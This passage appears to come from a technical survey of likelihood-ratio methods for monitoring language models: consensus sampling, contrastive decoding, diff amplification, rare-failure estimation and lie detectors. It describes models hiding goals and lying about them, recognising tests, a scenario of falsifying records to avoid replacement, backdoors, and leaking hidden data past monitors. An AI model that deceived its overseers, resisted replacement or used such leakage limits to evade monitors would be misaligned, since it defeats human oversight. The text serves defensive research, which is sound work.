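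A quantilizer can still be much more dangerous than the people it imitates. Suppose one in a thousand of their actions is harmful, and the harmful ones all score in the top 1% on the stated goal. Then 10% of the actions of a quantilizer with q = 1% will be harmful. A larger q would reduce the danger, but it would also make the quantilizer more like the people and less effective at its goal.

### Consensus sampling

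CLEANGEN and quantilizers both require someone to decide which model or distribution to trust. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, present a method that requires only a group of models, some of which are safe. The operator chooses a number s of models to rely on, without knowing which ones they are, and a maximum number of attempts, R. Each attempt works as follows:

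1. Pick one of the models at random and let it write a reply.
2. Compute the reply's probability under every model.
3. Divide the average of the s lowest probabilities by the average of all of them.
4. Accept the reply with a probability equal to the result.

If R attempts fail, the system declines to answer.

Here are two invented replies in a system of three models, with s set to 2.

| Reply | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Chance of acceptance |
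|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 0.010 | 0.008 | 0.009 | 94% |
| Output of a backdoor in model 1 | 0.9 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.0003% |

The method's risk is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. On each attempt, the chance of writing a particular reply is its average probability under all the models. Multiplying this by the chance of accepting the reply gives the average of its s lowest probabilities, which can't exceed its average probability under any s models, including the s safest. Summing over all harmful replies and R attempts gives the bound.

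An attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in more than one of the three models to get around this. Kalai and colleagues point out that jailbreaks differ from backdoors because the same jailbreak often works on many models.

Consensus sampling is also designed for harm that inspecting the output cannot reveal. A model can hide a message in an ordinary-looking image, and some such messages are provably undetectable from the image alone. But the image is much more probable under the model that hid the message than under the others. In a test with 30 prompts, one of three sources hid a 20-digit card number in each of its images. Consensus sampling never returned one of these images, whereas choosing a source at random would have done so a third of the time. The share of prompts on which consensus sampling returned nothing fell from 37% with one attempt to zero with four.

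This test was easy because the two safe sources were the same image model, so they agreed perfectly, and because the system could compute the third source's true probabilities. With only 30 prompts, the true rate of unsafe images could be as high as 12%.

The bound also means that a bad model can leak at most log₂(R + 1) bits per reply. With four attempts this is about 2.3 bits, so leaking the 67-bit card number would take at least 29 replies. An attacker with enough replies could still collect the whole number, because the limit applies to each reply separately.

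The main practical obstacle is that safe models may rarely agree. Kalai and colleagues measure agreement by overlap, which is the sum, over all replies, of the lowest probability that any safe model gives each reply. If two of three models are safe and have an overlap of 0.2, the probability that the system fails to answer within R attempts is at most 0.9^R. Getting this limit below 1% takes 44 attempts, which also raises the limit on risk to 44 times the safe models' average. For long texts, the overlap between separately trained language models can be exponentially small, and the system would then almost never answer. The method is better suited to yes-or-no decisions and other short, tightly specified outputs.

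*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes Reliable Consensus Sampling, a variant of consensus sampling that records the acceptance probabilities after failed attempts and uses them to identify models that are unsafe for a particular task.

### When the trusted model is an imitation

Developers who use reinforcement learning often limit a model's KL divergence from a trusted model instead of capping the ratio for every text. This is a much weaker constraint, because a rare text with an enormous ratio has little effect on an average. If the trusted model does harm once in a million replies, a model with a KL divergence of 1 from it could do harm in 9.5% of replies. Capping every text's log-ratio at 1 would limit the rate to at most three in a million.

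Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, raise the deeper objection that the trusted model is usually only an imitation of something people trust. Developers may have good reason to believe that certain human writers would never do a particular thing, but the reference is a model trained on what those writers wrote. Training penalizes the imitation heavily for giving too little probability to something the writers do, but only slightly for giving a little probability to something they would never do. If the writers never send threats but the imitation does so 0.1% of the time, a system with a likelihood-ratio cap of 20 could send threats 2% of the time. Its KL divergence from the imitation could be small even though its divergence from the writers was infinite.

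The problem is worst in new situations. Cohen and colleagues analyze an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation of the writers' behavior and gives more weight to those with shorter descriptions. For each explanation, there is another that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event, then predicts that the writers will do whatever earns the most reward. If the added behavior takes 20 bits to describe, the second explanation starts with at least a millionth of the first one's weight. Past data can't lower that ratio, because both explanations predicted it equally well.

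An agent allowed to raise probabilities a millionfold could wait for a simple unprecedented event and then pursue reward without restraint. More training data helps only by making such events harder to find, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly.

A tight cap would still help, because a cap of 20 keeps the one-in-a-million behavior below one in 50,000. But the analysis covers everything an agent does over its lifetime, and a cap of 20 on all of that would leave the agent little room to outperform the imitation.

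The proof is about an ideal imitator, and Cohen and colleagues say that current systems are too weak to fail in exactly this way. They also trained a language model with reinforcement learning while limiting its divergence from Mixtral 8x7B, a pretrained model. Mixtral tended not to give simple behaviors very low probability, so the trained model could adopt them and stay within the limit, with results they describe as bad but not catastrophic.

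They propose solving this with an imitator that asks a person for help when it is uncertain, instead of spreading its probability over everything the person might do. An exact version would take too much computation, and they had no way to test the idea in practice.

The same uncertainty could affect a backdoor monitor. A trigger may make a prompt unlike anything in the reference model's training data, which could cause the reference to spread its probability over more tokens. A planted token is then more likely to have a probability above 5% under the reference, which is enough for CLEANGEN to accept it.

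## Contrastive decoding: steering and stress-testing models with the same ratio

CLEANGEN uses the likelihood ratio to reject a few suspicious tokens, but a program can also use it to choose every token. This method, called contrastive decoding, favors tokens to which one model assigns a higher probability than another does. Researchers first used it to make text less toxic and less repetitive. More recently, they have used it to exaggerate a model's faults so that testers can find them before release.

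### Steering away from a toxic model

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, used two extra models to make GPT-2 less toxic. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2, the anti-expert, on about 160,000 online comments that at least half of the annotators had marked as toxic. They fine-tuned another copy, the expert, on 1.4 million comments that no annotator had marked. As the original GPT-2 writes, the program adjusts its probability for each token:

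new probability ∝ p_base(token) × [p_expert(token) / p_anti(token)]^α

The symbol ∝ means that the program rescales the results to add up to one. The ratio is a two-reference score with the expert in the numerator, and α sets how strongly the ratio steers the output. Liu and colleagues set α to 2, so a token that is three times as probable under the anti-expert as under the expert keeps a ninth of its original weight.

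They tested the method on 10,000 harmless openings, generating 25 short continuations of each. The table gives the share of openings with at least one toxic continuation, and the perplexity of the continuations under a larger GPT-2, where lower means more fluent.

| Method | Openings with a toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 alone | 52.0% | 25 |
| Expert alone | 46.4% | 41 |
| More pretraining on non-toxic web text | 36.0% | 31 |
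| Steering with the anti-expert and GPT-2 itself | 19.1% | 52 |
| Steering with the anti-expert and the expert | 12.8% | 32 |

The expert did little on its own, so most of the benefit came from the contrast. Replacing the expert with GPT-2 itself still reduced toxicity but made the text much less fluent. Both fine-tuned copies had learned to predict online comments, so dividing one's probabilities by the other's cancels much of the topic and style that either would introduce alone.

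The references can be small and need little training data. Steering with the smallest GPT-2 worked about as well as steering with larger versions, and training on 650 toxic comments was enough to roughly match the best competing method. The references also reduced toxicity in a version of GPT-3 that Liu and colleagues could access only through an interface that returned the 100 most probable tokens. The share of openings with a toxic continuation fell from 51.5% to 11.1%.

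Steering a model away from negative text doesn't always make its output positive. Liu and colleagues also tried to produce positive continuations of openings that GPT-2 had always continued negatively. With a positive expert and a negative anti-expert, 36% of the continuations were positive, compared with 4% with the anti-expert alone.

### The plausibility cutoff

Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, showed that the method can work without any fine-tuning. They compared a large model with a small one from the same family, and searched for text with the highest log-likelihood ratio:

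log p_large(text) − log p_small(text)

Contrastive decoding is meant to fix two common problems in generated text. Searching for the most probable text leads to repetition, and sampling at random lets the text drift off topic. Both problems are worse in small models, so text that is much more probable under the large model than under the small one tends to avoid them. The table shows average scores per token on Wikipedia articles.

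| Text | Log-likelihood | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Repetitive machine-written text | −0.79 | 0.21 |
| Randomly sampled machine-written text | −2.93 | 0.59 |
| Human writing | −3.20 | 0.62 |

The ratio ranks the human writing highest and the repetitive text lowest. Likelihood alone gives the opposite order, much as image models assigned their highest likelihoods to squares of solid color.

But choosing tokens by the ratio alone has a serious flaw. Suppose there are three candidates for the next token.

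| Token | Stronger model | Weaker model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.05 | 6 |
| C | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 100 |

C has the highest ratio, although the stronger model gives it a probability of only 0.001. Li and colleagues therefore add a plausibility cutoff, which removes every token whose probability under the stronger model is less than a tenth of the top token's. Here the top probability is 0.6, so the cutoff is 0.06, which removes C and leaves B with the highest ratio.

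In a real example, the token with the highest ratio was "NetMessage", which made no sense in context. Its probability was about 3 in a billion under the large model and 8 in 100 trillion under the small one, for a ratio of almost 40,000. When Li and colleagues removed the cutoff, a measure of similarity to human writing fell from 0.92 to 0.01.

The cutoff also prevents errors when the next token is obvious. After the token "unic", both models gave "orn" a probability of about 0.99, so the ratio is almost exactly 1. Many bad tokens have higher ratios, but the cutoff removes them all and leaves "orn" as the only candidate.

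With the cutoff, human raters preferred contrastive decoding to a standard sampling method 2.6 times as often as the reverse for coherence, and 1.4 times as often for fluency. Contrastive decoding did not help with summarization, where the small model's preferred outputs were already good. The weaker model, which serves as the reference, has to have the faults that the user wants to remove. A model that predicts each word from only the previous two worked poorly in this role because it made different mistakes from the large model.

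### Tiny probabilities in a monitor

The same flaw affects monitors. A model sees very few examples of a token that appears once in 100,000 positions, so its estimate of that token's probability is rough. If the weaker model's estimates for B and C were each too low by 0.00001, correcting them would halve C's ratio to 50 and leave B's at 6.

How often this matters depends on who wrote the text. When the monitored model wrote it and is in the numerator, tiny numerators are uncommon, because the model seldom generates tokens it gives very low probability. But prompts, and replies scored by two models that didn't write them, can contain misspellings, surnames and random strings that are nearly impossible under both models. One token with a ratio of 100 adds 4.6 to the log-ratio of a text, more than the 3.0 for the entire sentence "You should never apologize".

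A monitor scores existing text, so it can't choose a different token, but it can limit the effect of a bad estimate, for example by adding a small constant to both probabilities before dividing. Adding 0.001 reduces C's ratio from 100 to about 2, and B's only from 6 to 5.9. Like other ways of discounting rare tokens, this can hide a harmful token.

A tiny denominator is less of a problem when the numerator is large. A planted token with probability 0.99 under the monitored model is suspicious whether its probability under a clean reference is 0.00001 or 0.0001.

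### Safety results from 2025 and 2026

Recent experiments have given conflicting results on how well contrastive decoding protects current models. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) report the most favorable result in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*. They studied attacks in which someone writes the first few tokens of a harmful reply and lets the model continue. These attacks work because safety training mostly affects the opening tokens.

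The defense compares a chat model with its pretrained base model at every step. If a token is more probable under the base model, the program lowers the token's score in proportion to the difference. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this cut the success rate of attacks that supplied four tokens from 47.5% to 0.2%. Scores on most of nine benchmarks changed by less than two points, although the score on one about toxic language fell from 53.3 to 48.6. Most of these benchmarks are multiple choice or require only a very short reply, so they don't show whether the model can still write well at length.

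Bach and colleagues found that their defense mostly penalized punctuation, formatting and common words, and that few of the penalized tokens were harmful in themselves. This is further evidence that a ratio between a chat model and its base model reflects style as well as safety.

Hu, Huang and colleagues (*CARE*, 2025) found a much worse trade-off. They steered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct away from an uncensored copy that they had also prompted to behave badly. Full-strength steering reduced the share of harmful replies from 12.28% to 6.55%. But the quality score for replies that needed no steering fell from 64.5 to nearly zero, based on comparisons with GPT-4o's replies.

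Hu and colleagues attribute the collapse to steering every reply, including harmless ones. The formula they give may also have contributed, because it subtracts α times the copy's scores from the original model's, leaving only the log-ratio when α is 1. It also has no plausibility cutoff, and contrastive decoding without a cutoff had produced unusable text in 2022.

Steering only when a guard model flagged a problem worked much better. The system hides the latest 40 tokens from the user while the guard model checks them. If the guard model finds a problem, the system deletes those tokens and rewrites them with contrastive decoding, up to five times. This reduced harmful replies to 4.57%. The overall quality score was 49.6, compared with 0.01 when steering was always on.

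Hu and colleagues rewrote the text more effectively without the ratio, by having the model write a short criticism of its own reply and continue from there. The rate of harmful replies was then 4.53%, and quality rose to 56.0. An operator who already has a good guard model may therefore gain little from adding contrastive decoding.

*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) supports the case for intervening less often. Three other steering methods that intervened frequently made already safe replies less helpful and less safe.

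The extra computation a second model requires is another obstacle, so Bach and colleagues later built their correction into training. *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (2025) instead uses a small safety-trained model to steer a large one, which requires only that the two share a vocabulary. Contrastive decoding can also correct excessive caution. In *Steering Multimodal Large Language Models Decoding for Context-Aware Safety* (2025), a study of models that read images, it made words such as "sorry" less likely in one case and strengthened refusals when a scene contained a subtle danger.

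### Amplifying rare behavior

Testers can use the same arithmetic to move a model toward a fault. In Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, Santiago Aranguri and Tom McGrath (2025) introduced logit-diff amplification, which exaggerates whatever a round of training changed. Logits are the scores that a model converts into probabilities. The method computes them before and after training and samples each token from

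amplified logits = after + α × (after − before)

This is the same as multiplying each token's probability after training by (p_after / p_before)^α and rescaling. Suppose training raised the probability of a bad opening word from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. An α of 1 raises it to about 1 in 100, and an α of 2 to about 1 in 11. If a bad reply depends on several such words, the increases multiply.

Aranguri and McGrath tried this on three kinds of training.

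| Training | Behavior | Normal rate | Amplified rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on medical advice, 5% of it bad | Harmful answers about a marriage | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
| First 5% of a reinforcement learning run | Agreeing to say something harmful | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |
| Fine-tuning that planted a backdoor | Writing the planted phrase without the trigger | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |

The reinforcement learning result is especially useful because the method revealed a coming problem when only a twentieth of the training was complete. By the end of the run, the model agreed to the request in 1 of 100 replies without any amplification.

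Some of the answers that a language model judged harmful were mild. One advised a user who was fed up with her husband to try building a friendship with him before leaving. The backdoor result also depended on both backdoored models occasionally writing the planted phrase without the trigger. A better-hidden backdoor might leave nothing to amplify.

The right α varies widely. It was 0.3 for the medical advice, 1 for the backdoor and 20 for the reinforcement learning run, where the early differences were tiny. Too high a value makes the text incoherent. Goodfire also warns that the method is meant for finding behaviors and overestimates how common they are.

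*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* presents a related method that amplifies the difference between a fine-tuned model and its base. It argues that earlier comparisons often fail to isolate the unusual behavior auditors are looking for.

Anthropic has used logit-diff amplification to test a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, published in September 2025, compares the model with Claude Sonnet 4 and with a version of Sonnet 4.5 from partway through training. The tests included invented situations that gave the model a chance to misbehave, for example by falsifying sales records to avoid being replaced.

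Sonnet 4.5 was already more likely than the other two to write that such a situation looked like a test. With α set to 1, the amplified model did so more often and earlier in its replies. In one example, Sonnet 4.5 analyzed a proposal to split up its monitoring system without mentioning a test, while the amplified model wrote that the scenario seemed designed to pressure it.

Anthropic takes examples like this as a sign that Sonnet 4.5 may internally represent a situation as a test even when it is unlikely to say so. The evidence is only suggestive, because an amplified model can do things the real one never would. But it gives operators a reason to be careful when calibrating a monitor on test conversations, since a model that recognizes tests may behave differently with real users.

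Amplification also made the model blunter. When a user made a factual mistake, it sometimes began its reply by offering a "reality check". Anthropic suggests this happens when training against flattery goes too far.

### Estimating the rate of rare failures

If a test of 2,000 replies finds no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.15%, at 95% confidence. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, October 2026) uses amplification to estimate the actual rate.

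The main example is a Qwen3-8B model fine-tuned to write code that compares two secret passwords safely. A reply fails if it uses an ordinary equality check, because the time the check takes can leak information about the secret. Measuring the failure rates of the original and fine-tuned models directly took a few hundred thousand replies.

**Amplify.** Fine-tuning made this failure rarer, so ALE reverses the change. If d is the log-ratio of the original model's probability for a token to the fine-tuned model's, ALE samples from

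log p_α = log p_original + α × d − log Z

where log Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Setting α to −1 gives the fine-tuned model and 0 gives the original. Higher values continue in the same direction until failures are common.

**Locate.** The best α for measurement makes failures common enough to count but stops before the rate levels off. Finding it by checking replies at many settings would be expensive. ALE instead uses the KL divergence D of the amplified model from the original, which requires no labels. If amplification changed only whether a reply fails, then D would depend on the failure rate P and the original model's failure rate q:

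D = P log(P / q) + (1 − P) log[(1 − P) / (1 − q)]

When every reply fails, D equals −log q. The level at which D stops rising therefore gives a rough estimate of q, which the formula can use to estimate P roughly for every α. Amplification also changes replies in other ways, so ALE uses these estimates only to choose the α at which to measure. In the password example, this gave an α of 4.5.

**Estimate.** ALE then generates 1,024 replies at that setting and checks them all. In the example, 124 failed, or 12.1%. To work back to the real models, it needs to know how quickly the logarithm of the failure rate changes with α. Each failed reply provides evidence about this through the sum, over its tokens, of

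d(token) − average d of all possible tokens at that position

The average of this sum over all failed replies estimates the slope. If the slope were 1.5, the original model's failure rate would be 12.1% × e^(−1.5 × 4.5), or about 1 in 7,000. The fine-tuned model is one step further away, so its rate would be about 1 in 32,000.

Reichherzer and colleagues compared 41 estimates with direct measurements, and 37 were within a factor of three, at failure rates down to about 1 in 100,000. The median error was a factor of about 1.4, both for short expressions like the password check and for longer functions. When they used the same number of labels for direct sampling, they found no failures in 30 of 49 measurements on short expressions.

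The method assumes that the logarithm of the failure rate is linear all the way back to the real model. Importance sampling avoids this assumption by weighting each failed reply by its likelihood under the real model divided by its likelihood under the amplified one, but it can count only the failures that appear in the amplified model's replies.

This made a large difference for one function, where none of the real model's failing programs appeared in the amplified sample. The importance sampling estimate was 1.3% of the true rate, while the straight-line estimate was 1.3 times the true rate. When the amplified sample did include most of the real failures, importance sampling was usually more accurate. In the worst such case, the straight line overestimated the rate by a factor of five.

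The evidence is still narrow. It covers one base model, fixed prompts and short pieces of code, and the 41 comparisons include only failures that direct sampling had found at least five times. A program also has to recognize the failure, and what it counts may not be what an operator cares about. In direct measurements of two fine-tuned versions, all the code counted as a failure used the safe function but failed the security test because it didn't catch an error.

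Anyone who has both versions of a model can also use the same arithmetic to weaken its safety training.

### Reading the purpose of a fine-tune

Amplification produces text that someone still has to read and judge. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, published in August, look at the logits directly. The simpler version of their method has three steps:

1. Run the original and fine-tuned models on ordinary web text, using the first 30 tokens of 1,000 passages.
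2. At each position, list the 100 tokens whose logits fine-tuning raised the most.
3. Count how often each token appears in the 30,000 lists.

If someone has fine-tuned a model on documents about baking cakes, "cake" may appear in many of the lists even though the passages have nothing to do with baking.

The hardest test used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what AI grading systems prefer, and then trained to hide them. One belief was that graders favor recipes containing chocolate, even when chocolate makes no sense. Diff Mining found words related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs, including "chocolate", the programming language "Kotlin" and the names of several chemical elements. On Spanish text, it also found words for colors, which matched a belief about Spanish replies.

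These words are only clues. "Kotlin" points to the subject of a false belief, but an auditor would still have to discover that the belief concerns a particular feature of the language. Kocher and colleagues could also compare the words with the list of beliefs, which a real auditor wouldn't have.

Diff Mining can use changes in very improbable tokens, which a plausibility cutoff would exclude, because it combines evidence from many positions. A random error in one estimate has little effect on a count over 30,000 positions, but a small change that recurs throughout the text stands out. Amplification can miss such changes, because making a very improbable token likely enough to appear may require an α that ruins the text.

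Kocher and colleagues also compared their method, Diff Mining, with the activation differences that Minder and colleagues used. Diff Mining found more relevant words at every level of dilution they tried, including when the training data contained twice as much ordinary text as fine-tuning text.

Other token-level comparisons have been less informative. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) looked for the tokens on which two models disagreed most, and found mainly differences in formatting. They also tried two methods that compare only the models' written replies. Neither detected that a fine-tuned Gemma model assumed its users were women, because the model almost never revealed this in its replies to 1,000 real prompts. Kempf and colleagues conclude that the methods in their study haven't been tested enough for auditors to rely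 on them alone.

### What tests before release can and can't replace

Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) points out that standard safety tests cover only problems people have already thought of. Comparing two versions of a model can reveal problems those tests miss, which developers can fix before release. If they can't fix a problem completely, they can use the amplified replies as examples for training a guard model or a skewed reference.

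An estimated failure rate also helps an operator decide whether a runtime monitor is practical. If the ALE estimate is one failure per 100,000 replies, a monitor with a 1% false positive rate would raise about 1,000 false alarms for every failure it caught, even if it missed none. The operator might do better to retrain the model, or to run the monitor only on the kinds of request where the failure does the most harm.

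But a test before release can't identify which replies to real users are bad. It covers only the prompts that testers tried, so it can miss failures caused by a new jailbreak or a newly connected tool. ALE's estimates apply to particular prompts, so even an accurate rate of 1 in 100,000 may not hold for an attacker's prompt.

Comparing two versions of a model also misses any fault they share, for the same reason that monitoring misses a fault shared by the monitored model and its reference. Amplification would also miss a backdoor that leaves no trace without its trigger, but a monitor with a clean reference might catch it when an attacker uses the trigger.

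Steering every reply at runtime doesn't replace a monitor either. It may prevent some harmful replies, but it doesn't alert the operator when someone repeatedly tries to misuse the model.

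## Deception and the limits of comparing probabilities

Suppose a user asks an assistant to save a file, and the assistant replies, "The file was saved." In one conversation this is true, but in another the software returned an error and the assistant is lying. If the two reference models are given only the request and the reply, the likelihood ratio is the same in both cases, so any threshold that flags the lie also flags the true report.

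Showing the reference models the software's output can distinguish the two cases. The table gives invented probabilities for the reply under an honest reference and a skewed reference trained to cover up failures.

| What the references see | Skewed reference | Honest reference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request and reply only | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 |
| Also a message that the save succeeded | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 |
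| Also a message that the save failed | 0.90 | 0.01 | 90 |

The ratio jumps in the last row because an honest assistant rarely reports success after an error. But this jump depends on the reference models using the error message, and monitors don't always do so. The 9-billion-parameter guard model that Feng and colleagues trained caught fewer than 1% of similar false claims in MOOD.

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies et al., 2026) calls a lie contextual if something earlier in the conversation contradicts it, and introspective if recognizing it requires knowledge of the model itself. For example, a model with a hidden goal may deny having one, and an honest model with no hidden goal would give the same answer. To find out what a model believes in such cases, researchers can ask the same question without the pressure to lie, or rely on knowing what the model was trained to believe. More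 context can expose a contextual lie, but it can't expose the lie about the goal unless it contains evidence of the goal.

A false statement isn't always a lie. If the software wrongly reports success, the assistant will repeat the error in good faith, and an honest reference model would do the same.

### A limit on every detector

The file example is an extreme case of a general limit. Let p_good be the distribution of everything a monitor sees when the assistant behaves well, and p_bad the distribution when it behaves badly. If the monitor flags a set S of possible observations, then

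recall − false positive rate = p_bad(S) − p_good(S) ≤ TV

TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions, the largest value this difference can take over all sets S. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. In the earlier example with four possible replies, the distance is 0.49, and the ratio test reached this limit exactly (54% recall minus a 5% false positive rate).

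A result called Pinsker's inequality connects this distance to the KL divergence:

TV ≤ √(KL / 2)

If the divergence is 0.02, the distance is at most 0.1, so no monitor with a 1% false positive rate can have a recall above 11%.

At low false positive rates, the true limit is even lower. The cryptographer Christian Cachin derived a tighter one for steganography, the practice of hiding a secret message inside an innocent one. An observer who looks for hidden messages has the same problem as a monitor, since both must decide which of two distributions a text came from. Cachin measures the security of a hiding scheme by D, the KL divergence of innocent messages from messages with hidden content. If f is the observer's false positive rate and r is the recall, then

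f log(f / r) + (1 − f) log[(1 − f) / (1 − r)] ≤ D

The left side is the KL divergence between the observer's decisions, flag or not, on ordinary messages and on hidden ones. It can't exceed D because reducing a message to one decision can't add information. With D at 0.02 and a false positive rate of 1%, recall is at most about 4.4%. At the same D, an observer who never raises a false alarm can catch at most 2% of hidden messages. If D is zero, recall equals the false positive rate, so the observer does no better than flagging messages at random.

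These limits apply only to the data the monitor observes. The monitor can overcome them by collecting evidence over many replies or by observing other kinds of data, such as a tool's output, the model's activations, or the model's answer to another question.

### Using log-probabilities to detect lies

One early lie detector takes the last of these approaches. *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) describes asking a model a series of yes-or-no questions after a suspected lie and giving a simple classifier the difference between the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no" for each question. Some questions are about lying, and others test facts, such as whether Venezuela is in Asia. A third group has no clear answer, including one question in an invented language. Log-probabilities help because a lie may shift them slightly without changing the answer.

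Each kind of question gave nearly perfect results when the researchers used new prompts to make the model lie. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) reports that the detector was less accurate on lies that models told in pursuit of a goal, with an AUROC of 0.76. It also summarizes *Liars' Bench* (2025), a collection of lies and honest replies from open-weight models. Both this detector and a probe on the model's activations did little better than chance in many of the collection's settings.

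Cooney, Africa and Irving, of the UK's AI Security Institute, compared lies that a prompt induces with lies that training instills. To study prompted lies, they gave models trivia questions with system prompts that encouraged either honesty or lying, and kept only questions that the models answered correctly under a neutral prompt. To study trained lies, they fine-tuned two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models to have hidden habits and deny them. For instance, one version assumed that the user was female but said it had no information about the user's gender. They used honest answers to similar questions, such as whether the model knew the user's hair color, as controls.

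The table gives the AUROC and the median balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of honest replies correctly accepted, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Detector | Accuracy, prompted lies | Accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |
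| Probe on activations during the reply | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on activations while answering "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

All three detectors did much worse on trained lies, and the log-probability detector lost the most in both accuracy and AUROC. The first two detectors' accuracy fell to about chance, but their AUROCs did not. Part of the problem was therefore that thresholds set on ordinary conversations did not work well for trained lies.

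The researchers then prompted the original models to keep the same secret about gender, instead of fine-tuning them to do it. The first two detectors still did poorly, so they seem to have trouble with this kind of lie whether it comes from a prompt or from fine-tuning. The probe that used a direct question did well, with an accuracy of 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its decline on the fine-tuned models.

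A language model that read the lying model's written reasoning did best on trained lies, with an accuracy of 0.82. But Cooney and colleagues kept only lies in which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief, which gave this detector an advantage.

Hollinsworth and colleagues report much better results on eight fine-tuned models, seven of which came from Cooney and colleagues' work. They compared each model's denials of its own hidden goal with its denials of goals it didn't have. Their simplest detector adds the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and computes

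log p(No) − log p(Yes)

This is a log-likelihood ratio that compares two answers under one model, rather than one answer under two models. Its median AUROC was 0.913, compared with 0.908 for a large probe that used activations from many layers and tokens. The direct question may explain part of the improvement over the log-probability detector in the table, which used unrelated questions. The two groups also compared different sets of replies, so the results don't isolate the effect of the question.

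Hollinsworth and colleagues also compared two models that both denied having a particular hidden goal, which only one of them had. With the models' reasoning removed, the two sets of conversations had the same structure, but the probe separated them with an AUROC of 0.995. A two-reference score would have no basis for separating them, because it never uses the monitored model. A one-reference score might do little better, since an honest model is also very likely to deny having a hidden goal.

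But this kind of detector depends on what the model believes at the time. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained one model to steer business customers toward a fictional cloud provider called Bird Labs and to behave normally with free users. At a 2% false positive rate, the probe flagged 94% of the denials made to business customers but only 2% of those made to free users. The researchers suggest that the model may, in a sense, not believe it has the goal when talking to free users. An auditor who tested the model only as a free user would then miss the goal.

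Another approach is to ask the model how likely its answer is to be true. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) asked models for this estimate and, separately, for how firmly they could defend the answer. Models often reported that they could defend a deceptive answer firmly while giving it a low chance of being true. Using low estimates to detect lies gave an AUROC of up to 0.99 when a prompt had requested the lie, and up to 0.89 when the lie arose from pressure in the scenario.

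The probabilities of the reply's own tokens were harder to interpret because the direction they shifted when a model lied depended on the model. A threshold that works for one model could therefore score another model's lies as more honest than its truthful replies. Reported belief can also mislead. Asad and colleagues tested models with backdoors that made them answer factual questions incorrectly after a trigger, such as an informal greeting. Some of these models rated their false answers as very likely to be true.

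### Log-probabilities compared with activations

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much each kind of access helps a lie detector. They used conversations from *Liars' Bench* in which four open-weight models with 24 to 72 billion parameters judged whether statements were true. A reply counted as a lie if a prompt had told the model to deceive and the model gave the wrong verdict on a statement it otherwise judged correctly.

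The simplest detectors used only the text of the question and reply. Others added eight numbers summarizing the reply's log-probabilities, and the rest also used activations from one or more layers. The table gives average AUROCs for three combinations of access and training data.

| Access | Training conversations | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Text, with or without log-probabilities | 3,000 | 0.90 |
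| Text, log-probabilities and one layer of activations | 100 | 0.92 |
| Text, log-probabilities and one layer of activations | 3,000 | 0.98 |

Adding one layer of activations helped more than using thirty times as much data. Each additional layer raised the AUROC by at most 0.01 on average. The benefit varied by model. With text alone, the AUROC was 0.91 for Google's Gemma but 0.78 for Mistral, so there was much more room for activations to improve it for Mistral.

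This advantage mostly disappeared on new kinds of lies. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one new kind, a model changed its answer under pressure. Detectors had the highest AUROC on these lies when they used log-probabilities, and a somewhat lower one when they also had activations. With 3,000 training conversations, they did no better than chance on Llama (0.49) or Mistral (0.47).

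Goyal and colleagues suggest that a detector can learn few details specific to one kind of lie from eight log-probabilities, but many from activations. More training data also made detection of new lies slightly worse on average. An operator who can't predict what a model will lie about therefore can't assume that more access to the model will improve detection.

None of these experiments scored lies with a pair of reference models, one honest and one deceptive. Such a pair might detect contextual lies well if both models received the tool outputs. For introspective lies, the evidence favors methods that question the monitored model or use its activations.

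### Faults that both models share

If a monitored model and its reference have learned the same falsehood, the ratio can't reveal it. Suppose the monitored model repeats a false historical claim with probability 0.80 and the reference repeats it with probability 0.75. The ratio is 1.07, about the same as for any ordinary sentence. Two models can easily learn the same falsehood, because developers train on much of the same web text, fine-tune on outputs from one another's models, and often build both models from the same original.

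Political censorship is a realistic example. Hollinsworth and colleagues used 90 politically sensitive questions on which models developed in China are known to make false statements. They considered an operator who has access only to such models and so can't expect a second one to flag the falsehoods. A clean reference model from the same group couldn't be expected to flag them either.

A reference with a different history, such as a model from another country or an earlier period, is less likely to share the fault. It is also more likely to differ in tokenizer, abilities and style, which all add noise to the ratio. Training two references to differ on a falsehood works only if someone already suspects that falsehood.

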